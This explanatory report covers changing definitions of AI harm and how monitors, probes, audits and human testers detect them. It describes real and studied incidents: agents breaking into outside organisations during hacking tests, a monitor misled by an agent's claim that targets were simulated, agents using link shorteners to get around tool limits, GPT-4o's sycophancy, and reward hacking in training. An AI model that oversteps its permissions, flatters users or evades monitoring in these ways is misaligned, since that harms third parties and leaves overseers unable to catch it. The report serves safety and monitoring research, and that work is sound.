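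Rule-breaking can also be hard to remove once an agent has learned it. Shen continued training an agent that already broke the rules, either with the penalty or on task reward alone. On the jobs with a limited number of requests, it still broke the limit in 34 of 48 attempts after training with the penalty, compared with 44 after training on task reward alone. Violations were far rarer when Shen used the penalty from the start. Developers who discover late that their training tasks rewarded violations may therefore find it hard to correct the agent's behavior.

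### Which experiments changed the harm definition?

Most of these experiments tested whether an agent could apply the same harm definition somewhere new:

| Experiment | What varied | Did the harm definition change? |
|---|---|---|
| Slutzky and colleagues | Task | No |
| Dai and colleagues | Tool | No |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | Words or tool calls | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Access to tools, wording | No |
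| Rodríguez and colleagues | Access to tools, surrounding instructions | No |
| Nawal and colleagues | Words or tool calls | No |
| Shen, limited requests | Permission, wording | Yes, in the instructions |
| Shen, publishing tasks | Task, rules for valid evidence | Yes, partway through the task |
| Das and colleagues | Task, purpose, recipient | Yes, with the setting |

Slutzky and colleagues' results partly agree with Shen's, though the two seem to conflict. On Shen's 32 publishing tasks, every agent did all the work in every attempt, but even the most careful one broke a rule in 7 of 64 attempts. Shen then moved tasks of this type into a public-services setting, with new descriptions and tool names. The agent trained with the penalty again did all the work, but it finished without a violation in only 22 of 48 attempts. Its caution transferred less completely than its skill, as Slutzky and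 colleagues' theory would lead us to expect.

The remaining difference may depend on whether the agent can read the rule. Shen's agents had the current limit in their instructions, so they could learn a general habit of finding the limit and staying below it, whether it was 9 requests or 17. Slutzky and colleagues' student, which filled in customer records, had to infer seven unwritten rules from examples and then work out how they applied to a new form. But Shen's training method was also different, and neither study tested the two explanations separately. A simple first test would be to put the seven rules in the student's prompt.

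Whenever the definition of a catastrophe changed, the agent could read the change in its inputs, so none of these experiments tested a change that leaves the inputs the same.

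## Do monitors built for one kind of harm catch another?

A monitor built for one kind of harm often catches another if the two involve similar actions. It does worse when the same action is acceptable in one setting and harmful in another, because it then needs reliable information about the setting. Anthropic tested this directly in its September 2026 assessment by running its monitors over transcripts of the exercises in which its models had attacked real organisations.

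### Four monitors and three incidents

The test covered the incidents involving Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and the internal research model. Anthropic reported these results:

| Monitor | Purpose | Evidence it sees | What it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Stop users from carrying out cyberattacks with Claude | Instructions and actions | Over 40% of turns in every transcript |
| Auto-mode classifier | Stop a coding agent from doing dangerous things its user didn't ask for | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's, 7% of the research model's |
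| Offline monitor | Find sabotage and unusually reckless acts afterwards | The transcript, including the agent's reasoning | About 1% of Mythos 5's actions, about 50% of Opus 4.7's during its attack, and the research model's incident |
| Blocking monitor | Stop agents that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet | The run in real time, before each action takes effect | The behaviour in the incidents, reliably |

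The misuse classifiers triggered on the instructions, probably because the text described a hacking exercise. Anthropic therefore scored the models' actions separately, and the 40 percent figure comes from those scores. In Anthropic's products, a single flagged turn is enough to end a session.

But many of the flagged turns came before the models had reached the internet, when they were still attacking practice targets with permission. The classifiers were detecting hacking, whether or not the target was real. They would presumably have flagged the same turns in a properly sealed exercise, so they would produce the same flags on two matched networks, one sealed and one connected. Anthropic leaves these classifiers out of cybersecurity tests because they flag so much there.

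The auto-mode classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces most requests for the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier doesn't see the agent's own messages, so the agent can't sway it toward a bad decision. It doesn't see the results of tool calls either, because these may contain hostile instructions. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching agents that went beyond what their users wanted.

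This classifier does well on the harm it was built for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Real mistakes are harder to catch. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which agents had overstepped, the classifier missed 17 percent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history. Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake when it assumed it had permission to attack a real company.

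The 66, 55 and 7 percent figures can't be compared directly with the 89 percent, because the incident transcripts also contain permitted actions. Even so, 7 percent is low. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and the classifier was instructed not to block intended exercises. The classifier's input didn't include the agent's claim that the targets were simulated, but its instructions may have led it to a similar conclusion.

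Auto mode also stops for human review after three denials in a row or 20 in total. If the denials were spread evenly, an agent with 66 percent of its actions denied would reach 20 after about 30 actions. An agent with 7 percent denied would take about 290 actions, and could do a lot of damage before the review.

### Where the monitor learns about the setting

The offline monitor, a version of Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a second filter, had the opposite problem. It read Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and concluded that the activity was permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1 percent to about 50 percent.

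A monitor that relies on the agent's account of the setting also adopts the agent's definition of harm. In the notation used earlier, c = g(x, z), where z is the setting, and ẑ is the agent's estimate of it. If the monitor takes ẑ from the agent's reasoning, it computes g(x, ẑ), which is the answer the agent already reached. The monitor can then still miss the harm, even if its rule g is fully up to date.

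A monitor that adopts the agent's account of its setting makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent misjudges its setting in one run in 100 and does harm each time. A monitor that judges the setting independently and catches half of these cases lets harm through in one run in 200. A monitor that adopts the agent's account misses nearly all of these cases, so it adds almost no protection against this kind of mistake. It could still score well in tests where the agents openly describe the harm they are doing.

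Removing the reasoning isn't a complete solution, even though the reasoning hid one incident. In the research model's case, the offline monitor raised the alarm only because the model noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the user's messages, tool calls or results in that transcript, and Anthropic suggests it may be hard to tell from these alone that any harm occurred.

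Developers could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and review anything that either version flags. That would have caught all three incidents, but it would also raise more false alarms. If one version wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary actions and the other 2 percent, the combination wrongly flags between 2 and 3 percent.

Telling the monitor about the setting directly would be better still. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to give their monitors the scope of each exercise, and to have a monitor end the run and alert a person if the agent goes beyond that scope. Such a monitor can read the agent's reasoning without relying on it to learn which targets are allowed. But someone has to write the scope down correctly, which nobody had done in the original incidents.

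Auto mode already receives some facts this way. Before code leaves a user's machine, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment after the safety company Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks. Across those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

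The blocking monitor can avoid part of the problem when an exercise is supposed to have no internet access, because any connection is then a violation, whether or not the agent thinks the system it reaches is real. When the monitor detects an attempt to connect, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The UK AI Security Institute's exercise deliberately allowed internet access, so a connection alone would not have been a warning sign. The monitor would have needed information about which targets were in scope.

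Anthropic also built this monitor after discovering the first incidents. Its success on them is evidence that a monitor can catch the failure it was designed for, but not that it would catch a different one.

### Training on one harm and testing on another

Developers can also train a monitor on one harm and measure how well it detects another. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained language models to recognise conversations in which a user wanted help with a cyberattack. They then asked the models whether an AI agent had done anything dangerous that nobody had requested. Without seeing any labelled agent transcripts, the models gained 75 percent of the improvement that direct training on such transcripts would have given.

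The 75 percent figure is the share of direct training's improvement that cyberattack training achieved, not the share of dangerous actions caught. For example, if direct training would raise a model's score from 0.80 to 0.92, cyberattack training would raise it to 0.89. The benefit also depended on how similar the two harms were. Cyberattack training helped more with dangerous agent actions than training on chemical harm did.

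Adding cyberattack examples improved the monitor even when some agent transcripts were already available. The gains continued when there were 14 times as many cyberattack examples as agent transcripts. Adding data from a related harm could therefore help when there are only a few examples of a newly recognised harm, as long as the two harms are similar and the related one has plenty of data.

Martin and Roger also found two ways a trained monitor can stop following its written question. In the first, which they call "overflowing", a model trained to answer "Is this a cyber attack?" began to flag requests involving chemical weapons or misinformation. An operator who wants to catch new harms might welcome this, but it produces false alarms if the other content is permitted or is assigned to another monitor.

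The second, "sticking", is more serious when a definition changes. The researchers trained a model on cyberattacks, then showed it similar conversations with a new question, "Is the user French?" It still said yes to the cyberattacks, although it had answered the new question correctly before training. The conversations looked the same as before, so the model gave its old answers. A monitor with this problem could ignore a new rule in exactly the cases where the old and new rules differ.

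Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both problems and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. Doing the monitoring training first and the ordinary training afterwards kept most of the benefit. When the researchers instead shuffled the two together, the monitoring examples had little effect because the ordinary examples far outnumbered them.

### Probes that read activations

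An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe takes little extra compute to run. But a probe learns what counts as harm from labeled examples, and it may learn superficial signs of harm instead.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but they detected between 0 and 43 percent of the harmful requests in two collections that weren't used in training.

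The researchers then replaced only the harmful part of each request, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless versions. When the researchers rephrased the harmless requests as well, most of the false alarms disappeared. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing of harmful requests, along with words such as "kill".

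A probe can also score harmful requests mostly above harmless ones and still be useless for deciding which to block. The usual measure of this ordering is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five models on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, and the probes separated the two with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999. The AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request about the same topic. Such requests can share much of their vocabulary, as with deploying malicious software and analysing it during an authorised investigation. At their original thresholds, the probes caught 94 to 100 percent of the harmful requests in these pairs but also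 blocked 69 to 99 percent of the legitimate ones.

In most pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its legitimate partner. But suppose the harmful and legitimate requests score 9 and 7 in one pair, and 5 and 3 in another. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 5 also blocks the legitimate request at 7. Even after Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was still 23 to 33 percent.

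Other kinds of probe blocked fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful ones. Training directly on matched pairs restored the distinction between harmful and legitimate requests for the three models on which Schwarz tried it, so those models' activations did contain the necessary information. Image guardrails also improved after training on matched pairs. But the wording in Schwarz's pairs still gave some sign of the user's intent. It wouldn't if two users sent the same request and only one had permission.

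An operator also can't assume that a threshold set on one dataset will work on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a case where it didn't. On an independent set of prompts, the paper's probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test of transfer between harms. Developers train a probe on four of six harm categories and test it on the other two. The probe passes if its AUROC on those two is at least 0.75. This is a modest standard, because a probe that just passes still scores the harmless example above the harmful one in one out of four random pairs.

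Li and colleagues also show that detecting a harmful request is different from detecting a harmful response. In one example, a user asked for a graphic description of domestic violence and the model refused. A probe trained on requests scored this example 0.998, while a probe trained to predict unsafe responses scored it 0.069. Each score was correct for what the probe was trained to detect. An operator who used the first probe to count the model's harmful responses would wrongly include this refusal.

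The second kind of probe worked well when the researchers trained it on labels for that purpose. On one model, it reached an AUROC of 0.983 on requests it hadn't trained on, and 0.973 on the harmful ones alone. It predicted the response from the prompt alone.

Changing what a probe detects still generally means training another one. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) is specific to one fixed policy on cyberattacks and one model. Extending the method to biological weapons would require new data, a clear policy and separate tests. The researchers hope to build probes that accept a written description of what to detect, but that remains an open problem.

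### Classifiers trained from a written list

A written list of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution, makes a classifier easier to retrain. Developers use the list to generate labeled training examples, so when the list changes, they can generate new examples and train the classifier again. Unlike a guardrail model that is given its policy with each request, the classifier follows the old list until it has been retrained.

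Anthropic used this method to change the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5. It had released the model with classifiers that redirected almost all biology questions to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules to allow more harmless uses, such as interpreting laboratory results, and asked experts for comments. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the retrained classifier sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to Opus 5.

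Part of that drop comes from looser rules, and part from a classifier that makes finer distinctions. Developers also have to check that the new classifier still catches what the rules forbid. Anthropic did this check and says the classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and on research that could be used for harm.

Anthropic also revised its cybersecurity classifiers to let all Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Because the new model was more capable, the company chose a wider safety margin, which means blocking more requests that are probably harmless.

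A better list can't settle cases that depend on who is asking. Anthropic classes penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's systems to find weaknesses, as high-risk dual use. Fable 5's classifiers can't check whether the client has agreed, so Anthropic expects them to block such work until it can better limit access to people it can trust.

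## How have changed definitions been noticed in practice?

In the best-documented cases, a changed definition came to light because something looked wrong to a tester, a user or another organisation. Targeted tests and large searches mostly came later, once somebody knew what to look for. The channels differ in what they can reveal and how quickly, though the speeds here are only rough:

| Channel | What it can reveal | Speed | What it misses |
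|---|---|---|---|
| Drift detector on inputs | New kinds of situation | Minutes to days | A new definition applied to the same inputs |
| Drift detector on errors | A rise in mistakes | As fast as new labels arrive | Small rises, and anything labelled under the old rule |
| Random audit with fresh labels | Any case that reviewers recognise as harmful | Days to months | Rare cases |
| Testers' unease | Behaviour that nobody has written a test for | Before release | Situations the testers don't try |
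| User complaints and appeals | Harm that users notice and dislike | Hours to days | Harm that users enjoy or that falls on someone else |
| Outside disclosures | Failures that another organisation has found | Days, once published | Failures that nobody has published |
| Regulators | Breaches of the law | Weeks to months | Incidents that never reach them |

### How a drift detector works

A drift detector compares recent data with a reference window of data from a period when the system was working well. It computes the same statistic for both, such as the average length of a message or the share of wrong answers, and raises an alarm if the two values differ by more than a threshold.

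Detectors that track only inputs can't reveal a definition change that leaves the inputs alone, as Solozobov confirmed with flipped loan labels. Detectors that track the predictor's errors can, but they need labels made under the new definition to determine which answers are now wrong.

Suppose a harm predictor was wrong on 2 percent of actions in the reference window. Reviewers now label recent actions, and the detector counts the predictor's errors in the latest 500. It should find about 10 if nothing has changed. If the alarm threshold is 20 errors, chance alone triggers an alarm in about one window in 300.

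If a definition change raises the error rate to 6 percent, a window contains 30 errors on average, and the detector raises an alarm about 98 percent of the time. But if the change affects only one action in 200, the error rate rises to 2.5 percent, and the detector raises an alarm in only about 3 percent of windows. To catch this smaller rise 95 percent of the time with an equally strict threshold, the detector would need a window of about 18,000 labelled actions, which would take reviewers about a year to fill at 50 labels a day.

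The detector also depends on which definition the reviewers use. If nobody has told them about the new definition, they will label by the old one, and the measured error rate will stay at 2 percent however large the change. A team that gives its reviewers the new definition already knows about the change, so the detector can only measure its effect.

Labels based on consequences avoid this problem. A customer who asks for a deleted database back is reporting a harm, whether or not the rulebook counts it as one. However, these labels arrive only after the damage, and some harms never produce one.

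### How many cases an audit needs

In an audit, people pick cases at random and judge them afresh. If a definition change affects a share q of cases, the chance that n random cases include none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the auditors need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q.

If one case in 200 is affected, the audit has to cover 598 cases, which takes about 20 hours at two minutes per case. If one in 10,000 is affected, it has to cover 29,956, which takes one person about 25 working weeks.

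The smaller audit needs 598 cases, while the drift detector needed 18,000, because the auditors can recognise an affected case. The detector only counts errors, so it has to separate the new errors from the ordinary ones. But auditors who recognise only half of the affected cases need to review 1,197 cases, and auditors who apply the old rulebook will never find an affected case.

Auditors can check fewer actions if they sample the kinds that a small change in the definition is most likely to reclassify, such as deletions, uploads or submitted forms. Suppose that a change reclassifies one action in 10,000, that deletions make up 1 percent of all actions, and that 80 percent of the reclassified actions are deletions. Then one deletion in 125 is reclassified. Auditing 373 random deletions gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one reclassified action, which would take 29,956 audits if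 auditors sampled from all actions.

The saving depends on guessing correctly where the definition has changed. In the same example, finding one of the other 20 percent of affected actions would take about 148,000 random audits of actions other than deletions. Choosing cases by the predictor's uncertainty is also risky, because the predictor may classify a newly forbidden action as harmless with complete confidence.

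An audit needs far fewer checks to find a fault when faults are common. In April 2026, Anthropic reviewed the environments in which it trains its models, freezing changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent for problems that included broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. If 10 percent of environments are faulty, a random check of 29 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty environment.

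Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

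The update's automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. People at the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody had explicitly asked these staff to check for it.

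OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the figures. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check on sycophancy. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this helped weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy under control. OpenAI then judged the model in the A/B test partly by the same kind of rating. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and the test.

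The fault became obvious within days of the update's release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes users complaining that the model was obsequious. OpenAI finished the release on Friday and monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter explanation.

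OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company changed its definition of a failure serious enough to stop a launch. Previously, the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured problems such as deception and hallucination (inventing facts), but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch.

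Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early testing phase in which users could give direct feedback.

OpenAI also wrote that many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier. This input shift made the model's existing tendency to flatter users more dangerous. Flattery about a poem is annoying, but encouraging someone to stop taking medication could do serious harm.

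The new criteria still left out emotional reliance. In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its research on this wasn't yet part of its release process. It didn't announce a plan to add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests until October.

We can't judge from one case how reliable testers' unease is. Testers may also have felt that other updates were slightly off when nothing was wrong, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. A less disruptive response is to write a test when a tester makes such a remark. A few dozen conversations in which a user proposes a bad idea might have been enough to reveal how readily the updated model agreed.

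In February 2026, Anthropic acted on a similarly odd sign while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments. This decision was easier than OpenAI's because the model had not been released.

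### Whose complaints arrive

User complaints worked quickly against flattery because many people found it irritating. They work less well when the user benefits from the harm or never learns of it. For example, if an agent reveals someone's private details to an employer, that person may never find out that an agent was involved.

Appeals, in which users ask a platform to reverse a decision, are better at revealing that a rule has been loosened than that it has been tightened. If an outdated classifier removed posts that Meta had newly allowed, their writers had a reason to appeal. When a platform adds a new ban, an outdated classifier leaves the newly forbidden posts up, so their writers have nothing to appeal and the platform has to rely on reports from other users.

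### From one disclosure to 481 million transcripts

Claude models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity exercises, and nobody noticed for months. The discovery began when OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outsider's machine during an exercise |
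| April | The earliest of three further incidents involving Claude models |
| 27 June | A security alert at OpenAI points to agents in a hacking test, but staff let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |
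| 23 July | Anthropic begins searching its test records and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has found three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and contacts the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the results of a much wider search |

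OpenAI's monitoring had raised alarms before the attack on Hugging Face. An alert in June was for a port sweep, in which a program checks many network connections for a way in. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. This judgement is hard during a hacking exercise, because agents following instructions also set off security alarms.

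A second alert on 5 July led staff to discover that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI took that copy of the service offline and blocked the routes it knew about, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI still didn't connect its agents with Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. It contacted Hugging Face the following day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, so the two companies realised they might be looking at the same attack.

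After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic knew to check its own records for cases where Claude had reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed. It searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents, covering six runs, within a day of starting. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't detected anything either, so the victims might never have complained.

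Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1 percent of those 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six. Even then, the reviewer would have had to recognise that the target was real.

To save time in the July search, Anthropic had an AI agent look for the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company discovered the gap in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was preparing to investigate. Anthropic found the fourth incident in those records about seven months after it happened.

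Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

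This is sampling near the boundary on a very large scale. If the seven runs in the four incidents correspond to seven transcripts, a purely random sample would have needed about 167 million of the 481 million to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The search could be much narrower because the change in definition had left a trace in the transcripts. Harmful and permitted attacks might use the same commands, but only the harmful ones involved a real network address. No such marker would have identified the conversations in which GPT-4o was too flattering.

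A wide search can also miss harms it wasn't designed to find. Anthropic found the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police only after publishing these results. Anthropic's October report on such milder cases also describes models using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-reading tool.

Other organisations checked their own tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta, like Anthropic, reported in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside them.

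The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its incident differently, since its agents were meant to have internet access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that on 28 July, three days after the harmful activity began, AISI detected "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems. AISI then investigated and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

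### Which channels came first

Of these cases, AISI's discovery comes closest to a drift detector giving the first sign. AISI noticed because the agents' harmful actions also changed the traffic leaving its systems. OpenAI's security alerts also came first, weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, but the people who received them didn't recognise how serious the behaviour was. Hugging Face was the first to identify an attack on its own systems.

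People noticed the model's flattery before any test detected it. OpenAI's testers suspected it first, and their suspicion was confirmed within three days of the public release. The A/B test had wrongly favored the model, and the sycophancy tests came afterwards.

Anthropic found the first three incidents in a search prompted by a disclosure from OpenAI, and the fourth while preparing for an outside investigation. The search of 481 million transcripts confirmed those four and gave some assurance that there were no more like them. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it took three days from the disclosure to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

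Regulators mostly confirmed problems that others had found. The US road safety regulator opened its investigation into Waymo and school buses after media reports. By then, the company's own monitoring had already found a case. Rules that require companies to report serious incidents don't remove this delay. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, such duties begin only when the company knows about the incident.

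These cases probably make routine monitoring look worse than it is. A company that catches a problem through an ordinary audit may fix it without publishing anything, while a public failure or an attack on another company is much harder to keep quiet.

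## When should a system stop and ask, or choose only what can be undone?

A system should ask when the harm a question would probably prevent outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise prefer actions that people can undo. Neither safeguard requires the system to know the correct definition of harm in advance. A reviewer who knows the current definition can apply it when asked, and people can undo a reversible action after deciding it was harmful. But a system that asks only in unfamiliar situations won't ask about a familiar action that has just become harmful. Reviewers who get too many questions also stop reading them.

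### Learning from a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it the action they would take. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner's score is the product of those chances, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, so small risks add up. If each of 10,000 actions has a 99.99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it throughout is about 37 percent.

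The learner never sees these chances, because in reality people observe only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns from the mentor's answers, which it can carry over to similar situations. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and let μ(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. Plaut and colleagues assume that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ K · distance(x, x′)

for some constant K. If K is 0.1 and two situations are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's answer from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001.

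The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the run without a catastrophe minus the learner's own chance. Plaut and colleagues first prove that similarity alone isn't enough. They divide the possible situations into so many sections that the learner never asks about most of them, and choose the right action in each section independently. The learner has to guess in the sections it hasn't asked about, and the risks accumulate until a catastrophe is nearly certain, even though the mentor would have avoided one.

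The result is much better when the mentor's policy comes from a family simple enough that it could be learned if mistakes were harmless. Both the regret and the share of rounds with a question then approach zero as the run gets longer. The learner predicts the mentor's action with a standard method, which it updates by asking questions at random moments. It also asks whenever the mentor hasn't chosen the predicted action in any sufficiently similar situation.

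That paper evaluates the learner and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. In its sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), each one's actions affect the situations it faces later. An irreversible mistake in the first round then counts against the learner in every later round. The learner also has to earn rewards, so it can't stay safe by doing nothing useful. The average regret per round and the rate of asking still approach zero.

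In a run of T rounds, though, the limit on the share of rounds with a question shrinks slowly, like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers describe a situation. Ignoring constants, with n = 10 and a million rounds, the guarantee still allows questions in more than half of the rounds. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take 10^44 rounds. The 2025 paper acknowledges this weakness and suggests that starting with existing data could help a lot. The paper also assumes that the learner can measure similarity perfectly, which is still an unsolved problem.

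### Familiar actions under a new definition

Suppose the mentor has often approved deleting a scratch database, and the company then starts keeping customer records in it. If the learner sees only the command, the next deletion looks identical to the approved ones, so the distance is zero and the learner goes ahead without asking. Neither guarantee covers this case, because in both papers the mentor follows one fixed policy.

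Only the random questions can reveal the change. If the learner asks about 1 percent of actions at random, it carries out an average of 99 newly harmful actions before it asks about one, however rare such actions are. In the 2025 algorithm, the learner uses the answer to a random question only to improve later predictions, so the answer doesn't stop the action.

One answer may not change those predictions. The example algorithm in the 2025 paper keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, and each wrong prediction cuts a policy's weight to about 37 percent of what it was. If 20 earlier answers favoured a policy that permits the deletion over one that forbids it, it takes 20 opposing answers just to make the two weights equal.

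Developers who expect definitions to change could keep the rate of random questions from falling, give recent answers more weight and let an answer stop the action. Methods for data that change over time already do some of this. *Streaming Active Deep Forest for Evolving Data Stream Classification* (2020) describes a strategy that requests labels mostly for cases near the decision boundary but occasionally for cases far from it.

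A better fix is to include the rule's date or version in the learner's description of the situation. A familiar deletion under a new rule can then count as unfamiliar until the mentor has answered a question about it. This works only if someone records the change and the mentor knows about it.

### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the chance that an action would cause harm the system doesn't recognise, r the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss if the action goes ahead, and c the cost of asking. Acting without asking has an expected loss of p · L. After a question, the harm still happens if the reviewer misses it, so the expected loss is p · (1 − r) · L, plus c. Asking is worthwhile when

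p · r · L > c.

If a harmful action would lose $100,000, asking a reviewer costs $2, and the reviewer catches half of all harmful actions, the system should ask whenever the probability p that its action is harmful is above 2 / (0.5 · 100,000) = 0.00004, or one in 25,000.

The rule is a simple case of the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. The agent estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its choice on average, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

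But the agent estimates the probabilities itself. If its definition of harm is outdated, it may set p to zero for the actions that have just become harmful, and then no loss is large enough to make it ask. Developers can set a minimum p that the agent can't lower. With a minimum of one in 10,000, asking about a deletion that could cost $100,000 prevents an expected $5 of harm, so it is worth spending $2 to ask. Asking about an edit that could cost at most $1,000 prevents only 5 cents of expected harm. This method still requires a rough estimate of the worst outcome, but not a rule for every action.

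Reviewers also block useful actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 6 percent of the actions their task required. If a useful action is worth $50, blocking at that rate adds about $3 to the cost of a question and raises the threshold in the example from one in 25,000 to about one in 10,000.

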